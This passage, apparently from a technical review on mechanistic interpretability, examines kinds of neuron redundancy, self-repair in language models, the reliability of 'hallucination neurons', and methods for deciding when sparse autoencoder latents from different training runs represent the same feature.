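Broadly, a unit is redundant if removing it barely hurts the network's performance. This can happen for at least five reasons. One is that the unit has a near copy, and this is the only one that grouping by similarity reliably detects.

### Five kinds of redundancy

Copies, such as a and b in the running example, are the simplest kind. Any method that ignores scale groups them.

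A unit can also equal a combination of other units without closely resembling any of them. On the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the neuron u = ReLU(x₁) has activations 0, 1, 0, 1; v = ReLU(x₂) has 0, 0, 1, 1; and w = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has 0, 1, 1, 2, so w = u + v. But u and v are uncorrelated, and w correlates with each at only 0.71. A unit that equals the sum of 100 independent units with equal variances correlates with each at just 0.1. We can delete w if we add its outgoing weight to those of u and v. We could delete u instead, because u = w − v, but we can't delete both u and w.

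When a sample has fewer inputs than neurons, some neurons must be linear combinations of the others on that sample, whatever they compute on other inputs. If we record 2,048 neurons on 1,000 inputs, this is true of at least 1,048 of them.

In a third kind of redundancy, the layer spreads information so widely that most random subsets of neurons carry enough of it. Suppose 100 neurons all respond to the same signal, each with its own independent noise, and every pair correlates at 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.85, each neuron forms its own group. Yet we could discard 80 neurons at random and lose little, because the average of the remaining 20 would correlate with the signal at 0.95, compared with 0.99 for all 100 and 0.55 for one alone.

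A neuron may also be irrelevant to a given task. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and the task is to decide whether x₁ exceeds 0.5, then v is useless. Grouping would still keep v because no other neuron resembles it. If the task is to make the same decision about x₂ instead, v becomes essential and u becomes useless, although their activations are unchanged.

Finally, a unit may be a backup that matters only once another unit is gone. Suppose one neuron computes a = ReLU(x), a later neuron computes t = ReLU(x − a), and the output is a + t. For positive x, x − a is 0, and for negative x it is negative, so t is always off. If we set a to zero, t becomes ReLU(x) and replaces a exactly. Ablating either neuron alone therefore leaves the output unchanged, while ablating both makes it zero. In the table of activations, t is a row of zeros, so Kutomanov's procedure would set it aside with the neurons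 that are never active.

| Kind of redundancy | Does grouping by similarity find it? | A test that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Yes, if the method ignores scale | Comparing pairs of units |
| Linear dependence | Only when some of the units are also alike | Predicting each unit from all the others |
| Widely spread information | Not with a strict cut-off | Keeping random subsets |
| Irrelevance to a task | No | Measuring performance on that task |
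| Backup | No | Ablating units together |

A single redundancy score can't replace these tests. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) collects the meanings of the word in several fields and proposes to unify them as a distance from statistical independence. For normally distributed units with correlation matrix C, one version of the measure is −½ log det C. A pair of units that correlate at 0.9 scores 0.83, and nine units that all correlate with one another at 0.3 score 0.81, although only the pair contains a near copy. A dormant backup like t adds nothing to the score, because its output is constant and a constant is independent of everything.

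### Random subsets of wide layers

The best evidence that networks spread information widely comes from experiments that keep only a random subset of neurons. In the thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) trained image classifiers of increasing width, then silenced all but a random subset of neurons in the last hidden layer of the widest network for each task, without retraining. Beyond a critical size, these subsets made about as many test errors as full networks with the same number of neurons in that layer. In this range, the gap between a subset's error and that of a large ensemble of networks shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons, the same rate at which the error of an average of independent measurements shrinks.

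Doimo calls a subset above the critical size a clone and describes three signatures of redundancy:

- the subset alone classifies almost all the training images correctly;
- a linear map from the subset reconstructs the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly;
- the small errors that remain in this reconstruction are almost uncorrelated between neurons.

| Task | Neurons in the last hidden layer | Approximate clone size | Intrinsic dimension |
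|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits (MNIST) | 512 | 50 | 2 |
| Ten classes of small images (CIFAR-10) | 512 | 100 | 12 |
| A hundred classes of small images (CIFAR-100) | 1,024 | 200 | 14 |

The intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many coordinates it takes to describe the layer's activations. It is far below the clone size in all three cases, so even a clone contains many more neurons than the minimum.

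Clones appeared only when Doimo trained networks with weight decay and continued until they made almost no training errors. A ResNet50, a common image classifier, had no clones even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer. It was trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset and still got about 8% of its training images wrong. Widening the last layer alone was not enough either, since the test error hardly changed when Doimo did this to a narrow network.

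On CIFAR-10, the full network stopped making training errors around epoch 160 of 200, and random subsets of 128 and 256 neurons did so over the next 20 or so epochs. Over the same period, the test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9%. Doimo attributes this to extra neurons repeating useful features instead of fitting noise, which would help explain why very wide networks generalise well. The timing fits, but the training schedule also lowered the learning rate during those epochs, which often reduces test error by itself.

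The three signatures concern sets of neurons rather than pairs, so they don't establish that a layer contains groups of nearly identical neurons, although Bi and colleagues describe this line of work as showing such groups. Suppose a layer of 512 neurons consists of 12 distinct neurons, each with about 43 copies. A random 100 would almost certainly include at least one copy of each, so the layer could show all three signatures. A layer in which every neuron mixes 12 signals in its own proportions could also show them, without any two neurons being alike. Grouping nearly identical neurons would reduce the first layer to 12 neurons and leave the second at 512.

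Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested 30 pre-trained image models in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They kept a random subset of neurons from the last hidden layer and trained a new linear classifier on them for each of several tasks. With 20% of a ResNet50's 2,048 neurons, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the whole layer's. The table gives the share of neurons they could discard at random and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

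| Model | Neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The same ResNet50 layer needed about 200 random neurons for CIFAR-10 and about 1,600 to tell 102 kinds of flower apart. Calling a layer "80% redundant" therefore means little without stating the task and the accepted loss of accuracy. Average accuracy can also hide differences between classes. When Nanda and colleagues dropped neurons, accuracy fell sharply on a few classes and hardly changed on others.

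They also trained a network with a penalty on correlated activations, and the share of the layer they could discard barely changed. This suggests that the redundancy doesn't come mainly from pairs of similar neurons. The share did depend on the layer's width. A ResNet50 with only eight neurons in its last hidden layer needed more than 90% of the layer to match its full performance.

These results set a baseline for grouping methods. For example, the finding that 85% of BERT's units are dispensable is evidence for clustering only if the 15% selected by clustering perform better than a random 15%.

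### What duplicates do to ablation

Ablating duplicates one at a time can hide their combined effect, as it did for a and b when they fed a saturating neuron. Measuring only accuracy can hide it too. Suppose two copies of a neuron each add 3 to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer scores 2. The right answer scores 6 with both copies and 3 with one, so removing one copy doesn't change accuracy. Removing both lowers its score to 0, below the wrong answer's score, and accuracy on such inputs falls to zero.

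Measuring the score would have helped here, because it falls by 3 each time. But if ten copies each add 0.6, ablating one lowers the score by only 0.6, a tenth of their combined contribution. A small effect may therefore mean either that a function is unimportant or that many units share it.

Researchers can check for sharing by comparing the joint effect of ablating several neurons with the sum of their individual effects, but the result depends on the output measure. In the two-copy example, ablating either copy alone has no effect on accuracy and ablating both has an effect of 100 percentage points, so the copies appear to interact. They don't appear to interact when the effect is measured on the score, because the individual effects are 3 each and the joint effect is 6.

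Checking every pair of neurons is rarely practical. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, which form about 103 million pairs. Groups help by suggesting which neurons to ablate together. If ablating each neuron alone has little effect and ablating the whole group does too, the group's function is probably unimportant for the task, unless units outside the group compensate.

### Self-repair in language models

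In language models, units outside the group often compensate, which researchers call self-repair. The backup heads did this when GPT-2 had to supply the name "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) first described their circuit, and named the primary heads "name movers" and the backup heads "backup name movers".

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar across whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt and tracked how much each later layer added to the score of the model's preferred answer. Later layers compensated most when the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, making up about 70% of the lost score. One proposed cause was dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network and so might encourage backups.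 They ruled it out as a necessary cause because the model was trained without it.

Only part of this response comes from other components taking over. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lower it less when the layer promoting that answer is removed. Rushing and Neel Nanda (not the Nanda of the random-subset study) illustrate this in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) with a component that adds x to a score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x, even though no other component has taken over.

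Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several models on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model's prediction improved after the ablation. Part of the self-repair came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its output. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this restored 30% of a head's direct effect. In the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair to two heads that normally suppress the name and do so less after the ablation.

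*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair in general is the release of existing opposition. In each of the four language models studied, one or two core neurons carried about half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. The researchers changed this signal in steps from its normal value to the value for the opposite verdict, rather than deleting it, and measured how much later units contributed at each step. For 68 of 81 units, the contribution followed a sloping line, with 52 units working against the core and 16 with it. The contribution of a backup that switches on after a failure should instead stay flat and then rise.

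In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed such a line, and all seven worked against the signal. This is good evidence that much apparent backup is constant opposition to the signal, but the other three did not fit. The four larger models were tested on only one task, and the 81 units were chosen because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just written, without any ablation.

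If one neuron consistently opposes another in proportion to the other's activity, their activations match, so a method that ignores outgoing weights may group them as copies. Dormant backups don't cause this error.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much each one's ablation effect grows when the primary heads are removed. In the name circuit, a documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The researcher has to know the primary heads before using this method. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

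*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a puzzle from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw seems to have made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without her throw. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the equivalent by holding some later heads at their normal values while they change earlier ones. Without this step, the backup name movers appeared more important than the primary ones, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.14. With it, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

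A score of 0.74 also suggests that the backups were doing something in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. A backup could therefore look unrelated to the head it replaces if both are recorded only on sentences like the one about Mary and John, while a broader sample might include inputs on which both do the same job.

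### Redundancy and degeneracy

Biologists distinguish redundancy, where identical elements perform the same function, from degeneracy, where structurally different elements can produce the same result. Two copies of a gene can be redundant. An example of degeneracy is the six different codons (three-letter units of the genetic code) that all specify the amino acid leucine. Unlike identical elements, degenerate ones may also behave differently from each other under other conditions.

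Self-repair in the name circuit is closer to degeneracy. After the name movers are gone, backup heads attend more to the missing name and raise its score. The suppressing heads attend less to it and so stop lowering its score. Both changes help to preserve the answer, by different means. Grouping by activations can find redundancy in the biological sense, but it has no particular reason to find degeneracy, because degenerate elements need not have similar activations. (The word has other meanings too. Bi and colleagues cite work in theoretical neuroscience that defines degeneracy as the uncertainty in an agent's beliefs about what caused its sensations.)

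### The case of "hallucination neurons"

This matters when researchers claim to have located a behaviour in particular neurons. A 2025 paper reported that a very small set of "H-neurons" predicts and influences hallucination, the tendency of language models to give false answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 348,160 MLP neurons, and in a medical version of it.

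The researchers had the model answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the neurons' activity. The classifier used an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with non-zero weights were the H-neurons. On three sets of questions (general trivia, biomedicine and web searches), the procedure selected four to ten neurons in Gemma 3 4B. These neurons predicted false answers very well in biomedicine, fairly well for trivia and poorly for web searches.

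Cavus and colleagues then checked whether the choice of neurons was unique. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, two runs typically shared between three fifths and four fifths of their neurons. When they replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which penalizes the square of each weight, only 3 of the 22 remained among the top-ranked neurons.

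L1 and L2 penalties treat copies differently. Suppose a prediction needs a total weight of 2 on two identical neurons. The L1 penalty is 2 whether the weights are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1, so the choice is arbitrary, and with near copies a tiny advantage can decide it. The L2 penalty is 4 for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1, so it favors spreading the weight evenly. With 100 copies, each gets a weight of 0.02, and all of them may rank below a less useful neuron that has no copies. Absence from the L1 list or a low rank on the L2 list is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is uninvolved.

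The correlations alone don't show that the selected neurons are unusual. Cavus and colleagues do not report how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner above 0.7, and many might, since there are hundreds of thousands of candidates. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half the variance unexplained, so these partners are not necessarily copies. But the transfer results suggest that different neurons carry much of the same information. The web-search and biomedical selections had no neurons in common, yet the web-search classifier was good at predicting false biomedical answers.

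The evidence that these neurons cause hallucination is weaker than the evidence that they predict it. Suppressing the trivia H-neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, but suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop. The reported significance test compares the suppressed model with the intact one, not with the random control. If the H-neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should also have raised accuracy. It may have fallen because the procedure selects neurons linked to right answers as well as wrong ones.

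The small effect of suppression could mean that the selected neurons matter little, or that neurons correlated with them compensate for their loss. Suppressing each selected neuron together with its close correlates would help distinguish these possibilities, and suppressing only the correlates would test whether the selected neurons are special. Cavus and colleagues propose a control using correlated neurons but have not yet run it. Until someone does, the results support the claim that a few neurons are enough to predict some false answers, but not the claim that hallucination is located in those neurons.

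## When two sparse autoencoder features are the same feature

The neurons of a trained network are fixed, but the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depend on how the SAE was trained and how many latents the researcher chose. Training a second SAE on the same model from different random starting weights (a different seed) produces a different set of latents. Researchers therefore need to know whether a latent in one SAE is the same as a latent in another, as well as whether two latents in one SAE duplicate each other. A latent found in only one SAE may reflect that SAE's training run more than the model.

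### Splitting and absorption

Latents in different SAEs often don't correspond one to one. In feature splitting, a latent in a small SAE becomes two or more narrower latents in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The SAE had separate latents for words starting with lower-case "l" and upper-case "L", and no single latent for both. This kind of splitting does little harm because both latents are easy to recognise.

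Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of the function of a more general one, is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent pointed only slightly in the direction for "starts with S", but it was active strongly enough to supply about as much of that direction as the main latent usually does. Ablating the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

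Absorption happens because SAE training rewards sparsity. Suppose reconstructing "short" always takes one unit of the "starts with S" direction and one unit of a perpendicular direction for the word itself. Two latents, one for each direction, have a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), so a penalty on total activation favours it.

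Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing wherever the specific feature was active. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

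Two SAEs could therefore each have a latent for "starts with S", and these latents could differ only in which words starting with S they fail to activate on. A sample without those words would show no difference between the latents.

### Decoder, activation and causal similarity

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) defines three ways to compare latents from SAEs trained at the same place in a model. Let h(x) and k(x) be the activations of two latents, let d and e be their decoder directions, scaled to length 1, and let E be the average over inputs.

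| Similarity | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | the directions the latents write | d·e |
| Activation | when and how strongly they are active | E[hk] / √(E[h²]·E[k²]) |
| Causal | how the model's output changes when each is removed | the same formula as for activation, with the changes in output in place of h and k |

On a finite sample, activation similarity is the cosine similarity between the two latents' activation vectors. It lies between 0 and 1 because latent activations are never negative.

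Decoder similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, or the reverse, even when both SAEs reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. Suppose the model's activation is always some amount z of a single direction. One latent could be active when z is at most 2, and another when z is larger. They have the same decoder direction but are never active together, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. For the reverse, suppose that two perpendicular directions always occur together in equal amounts, with one latent for each. The latents' decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

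Such extremes may be rare in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared latents from two GPT-2 SAEs. For pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, one measure accounted for 87% of the variance in the other.

Causal similarity combines the other two when the map from the activation vector to the output is linear. If a matrix J describes that map, removing the two latents changes the output by −h(x)·Jd and −k(x)·Je. The vectors Jd and Je are the same for every input, so they come out of the average:

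causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine of the angle between Jd and Je.

Two latents that are rarely active together therefore can't have a high causal similarity, whatever their directions. For latents that are active together, causal similarity depends on which directions affect the output. For example, the decoder directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the output depends only on the second coordinate, the latents push it in opposite directions. With an activation similarity of 0.9, their causal similarity is −0.9, and a researcher who compared only decoders would mistake them for duplicates. Real models are not linear, so the formula is only an approximation for them, and it works best when removing a latent changes the activation vector slightly.

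### Matching one latent to several

Suppose a latent in SAE A has activation 1 on four inputs, two with "l" and two with "L". In SAE B it has split into a latent with activations 1, 1, 0, 0 and another with 0, 0, 1, 1. Each half has an activation similarity to the whole of

2 / √(4·2) = 0.71.

With a threshold of 0.8, the original latent therefore has no counterpart, although the two halves together reproduce it exactly. In general, a part with a share s of the whole's energy (its summed squared activation) has a similarity of √s to the whole. Four equal parts score 0.5 each. If one part has 90% of the energy and the other 10%, they score 0.95 and 0.32, so only the larger part passes the threshold. Decoder similarity would match both halves to the original if they kept its direction, but it would also rate them as identical to each other, even though they are never active together.

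Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the threshold by using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of its SAE's total energy. A transport plan is a table that assigns the weight of every latent in A to latents in B, so that each row adds up to the weight of a latent in A and each column to the weight of a latent in B. Each unit of weight moved between two latents adds 2·(1 − similarity) to the plan's total, and they look for the plan with the lowest total. They also add a penalty that favours spreading weight out, which makes the best plan unique and easier to compute.

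In the split example, the plan assigns half of the original latent's weight to each part. With only these three latents, no other plan is possible. In a whole SAE, the plan depends on the transport costs, which favor moving weight to the two halves. The cost is 0.59 for either half, compared with 2 for a latent that is never active at the same time as the original.

Absorption gives a less obvious plan. Suppose that SAE A has a "starts with S" latent with activation 1 on ten inputs and a "short" latent with activation 1 on two of them. In SAE B, the "starts with S" latent has activation 1 on the other eight, and a combined latent has activation √2 on the two with "short". The energies are 10 and 2 in A, and 8 and 4 in B. Without the spreading penalty, the cheapest plan is:

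| From SAE A | To "starts with S" in B | To "short" in B |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" (energy 10) | 8 | 2 |
| "short" (energy 2) | 0 | 2 |

One fifth of the general latent's weight goes to the latent that absorbed part of it, the same as the share of its energy that was absorbed. The similarities alone are less informative. The two "short" latents have an activation similarity of 1, although the one in B also partly represents "starts with S". Their decoder similarity is 0.71.

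In a full SAE, all the latents compete for the same weight, so a plan's fractions may not measure splitting or absorption so precisely. The fraction for a pair of latents can also differ greatly depending on which latent's weight it is a share of. In one comparison of two SAEs, 98.75% of the weight of a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a similar latent in the other SAE, but made up only 55% of that latent's weight.

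### Confidence intervals and four language models

A plan calculated from a sample of text is an estimate, and the same text determines both the weights and the costs. Suvorikova and colleagues treat documents as the independent observations because the tokens within a document are related. In one of their methods, they repeatedly draw whole documents at random with replacement and recalculate the plan each time to see how much the results vary. In a simulation with a known answer, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 94.5% to 95.5% of samples.

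The intervals fail when rare documents matter. In another simulation, one document in 200 had a large effect on the plan. Of 200 samples of 64 documents each, 145 contained no such document, and the intervals from all 145 missed the true value. Coverage was only 27.5%, and raising it to 93.5% required samples of 4,096 documents.

They then compared SAEs trained from different seeds on four small language models. For TinyStories-1M, which was trained on children's stories, they used five SAEs with 64 latents each. About 1% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE with a decoder similarity above 0.7. When they used activation similarity with the same threshold, the share was 29% on stories about families and 31% on stories about animals. SAEs with so few latents are unusual, but the gap shows that the share of matching features can depend heavily on the similarity measure.

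The average transport cost between these SAEs, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.054 on family stories and 1.028 on animal stories, with a confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.030 for the difference. About 64% of the difference came from changes in the latents' weights and 36% from changes in their similarities, so it mostly reflects which latents the stories activated. The difference did not generalise to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M or TinyStories-33M, where the intervals all included zero with ten seeds and 3,072 latents per SAE.

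More consistently, weakly active latents matched worse. In the three larger models, latents with about 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the total cost, while those with the top 50% accounted for 16–29%.

The spreading penalty affects these results even when an SAE is compared with itself. In the main TinyStories-1M analysis, this comparison gave a cost of about 0.38 instead of 0. When a Pythia SAE was compared with itself under a weaker penalty, less than 30% of the weight from each latent went to the identical latent. In Pythia, weight spread over several latents is therefore poor evidence of splitting.

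### How many latents recur across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a simpler one-to-one matching. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP block in Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired the latents to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions (the latents' incoming weights). They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this criterion, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

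Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each new SAE, only about 1% would have remained unmatched. The chance of recurring evidently varies widely between latents, from almost zero to almost one.

The one-to-one rule can match at most one half of a split latent. Paulo and Belrose matched almost the same share of latents when they dropped this rule and let several latents have the same counterpart. It is therefore unlikely that most unmatched latents are parts of a split that kept the original direction, although some could be parts with new directions.

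The overlap depended considerably on training choices. Larger SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their latents, as did SAEs that allowed more latents to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total activation overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations on each input. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of latents recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs.

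Latents that didn't recur had worse descriptions on average, but some had very good ones. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, but its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A clear description therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would produce the same latent.

### Latents in SAEs of different sizes

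Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with different numbers of latents. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if a latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the combined SAE then counts it twice.

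A latent's maximum decoder similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE predicted fairly well whether adding it to that SAE would reduce the reconstruction error. For GPT-2, latents below 0.7, called novel latents, tended to reduce the error, while those above 0.7 tended to increase it. The latter are called reconstruction latents because they mostly repeat what the smaller SAE already contains. Between the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one were novel, including one for the phrase "make sure". The threshold for Gemma was lowered to 0.4, so 0.7 is not a natural boundary between same and different features.

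Leask and colleagues couldn't simply add reconstruction latents, so they swapped them for their counterparts. They grouped latents from the two SAEs by single linkage, using the same threshold, and swapped each group as a whole. They alternated between adding novel latents and swapping groups until they had turned the 768-latent SAE into the 12,288-latent one, and the average error fell at each stage.

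The groups also showed that latents in larger SAEs can combine several latents from smaller ones. A small SAE might use six latents for three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. A larger one might use nine, one for each combination, so only one has to be active. If the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular and contribute equally, the "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each and barely counts as a repeat of both. A latent combining three such directions would have a cosine of only 0.58 with each and would count as novel, although it contains nothing new.

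Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. Theirs described 49,152 GPT-2 latents using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four for each latent. For example, the latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

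The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these breakdowns miss much of what distinguishes one latent from another. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE would reveal a complete list of indivisible features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the SAE size that suits the task.

### Several latents for one continuous feature

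Splitting a category such as "starts with L" produces a few separate parts, but some features vary continuously. The days of the week form a cycle in GPT-2's activations. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle. Each latent learned to fire on one arc, and together they tiled the circle. This happened with 4, 8 and 24 latents, and the loss kept falling slightly as the arcs narrowed.

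When latents tile a circle, neighbours can look like near duplicates. If 24 directions are evenly spaced, neighbours are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.97. Single linkage would join all 24 into one group, even though latents on opposite sides of the circle point in opposite directions. The group describes something real, the circle, but no single latent can replace all the others. Tiling can also make two SAEs look more different than they are. If each run learns four evenly spaced latents, the second run's directions could be turned by 45 degrees from the first's. No latent in one run would then have a cosine above 0.71 with any in the other, though both sets cover the same circle.

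Tiling matters for large SAEs because it can use up latents that might otherwise represent rarer features. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on how quickly the benefit of adding latents to a common continuous feature fades, and on how quickly feature frequency falls from the most common feature to the least. If the benefit fades slowly enough, most new latents go to features the SAE has already found. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

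Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents and did not tile. Michaud and colleagues think this shape may be more realistic.

### An artefact of training or structure in the model

One view is that overlapping and unstable latents are artefacts of how researchers train SAEs. Absorption supports this view, since the sparsity penalty causes absorption even when the true features are simple and known. *Aligned Training* (2026) also supports it, tracing part of the instability to the separate weights that standard SAEs use for encoding and decoding. Aligning these weights during training made both ReLU and TopK SAEs more similar across seeds. The language model was the same throughout, so at least some of the earlier disagreement must have come from the SAEs.

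Agreement between seeds does not prove that the latents are right, however. If the loss favours absorption, every run may absorb features in the same way. Runs can also agree because they share starting weights, which is how *Aligned Training* explains the reported stability of another kind of SAE.

The other view is that the overlap reflects structure in the model that individual latents describe badly. A circle in the activations would be one example. The most direct evidence comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. They estimated how often each latent recurred, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. (The 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose found are not directly comparable,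 because the models, locations and SAE sizes differ.)

The unstable latents contributed little. Because they were active less often than the stable ones, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them, yet this damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did. Descriptions of unstable latents also concerned spelling more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

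Although the individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Some of this overlap was inevitable, because that part had an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the whole, and any two subspaces of that size must overlap. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds, which is stronger evidence that the latents were not random. In artificial data with features confined to a small subspace, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

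The two views are therefore compatible. The model may determine the region that a set of latents covers, while the seed determines how the SAE divides it. In that case, comparing whole groups of latents makes more sense than looking for a counterpart to each one.

### Grouping latents by their role on one prompt

Researchers who want to explain a particular answer can use a weaker standard of sameness. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method for tracing how a model produces its next word. The method replaces the model's MLP neurons with the latents of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the outputs of the MLP blocks. An attribution graph then shows which latents were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group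 latents into supernodes.

For example, a model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different letter cases and contexts. Only the first letter mattered for this prompt, and all three promoted the same later latents, so Ameisen and colleagues treated them as a unit. A prompt about capitalisation might require treating the three separately.

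Ameisen and colleagues group latents by the contexts that activate them, their effects on the output or their connections in the graph, depending on the claim they want to make. They also want the members of a group to affect later latents in the same direction. They tried clustering automatically by decoder directions and by connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so the grouping depends heavily on the researcher's judgement. For example, one latent in a group for "Michael Jordan" responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

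Researchers can check that judgement with interventions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They grouped the features before running any interventions. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated a "California" group taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

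This is good evidence that the "Texas" group as a whole represents the identity of the state, but as with Shilov and colleagues' groups of neurons, it doesn't show that the members are interchangeable. Some of the effects on other latents follow automatically from how the interventions work, so Lindsey and colleagues rely mostly on changes in the model's answer. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

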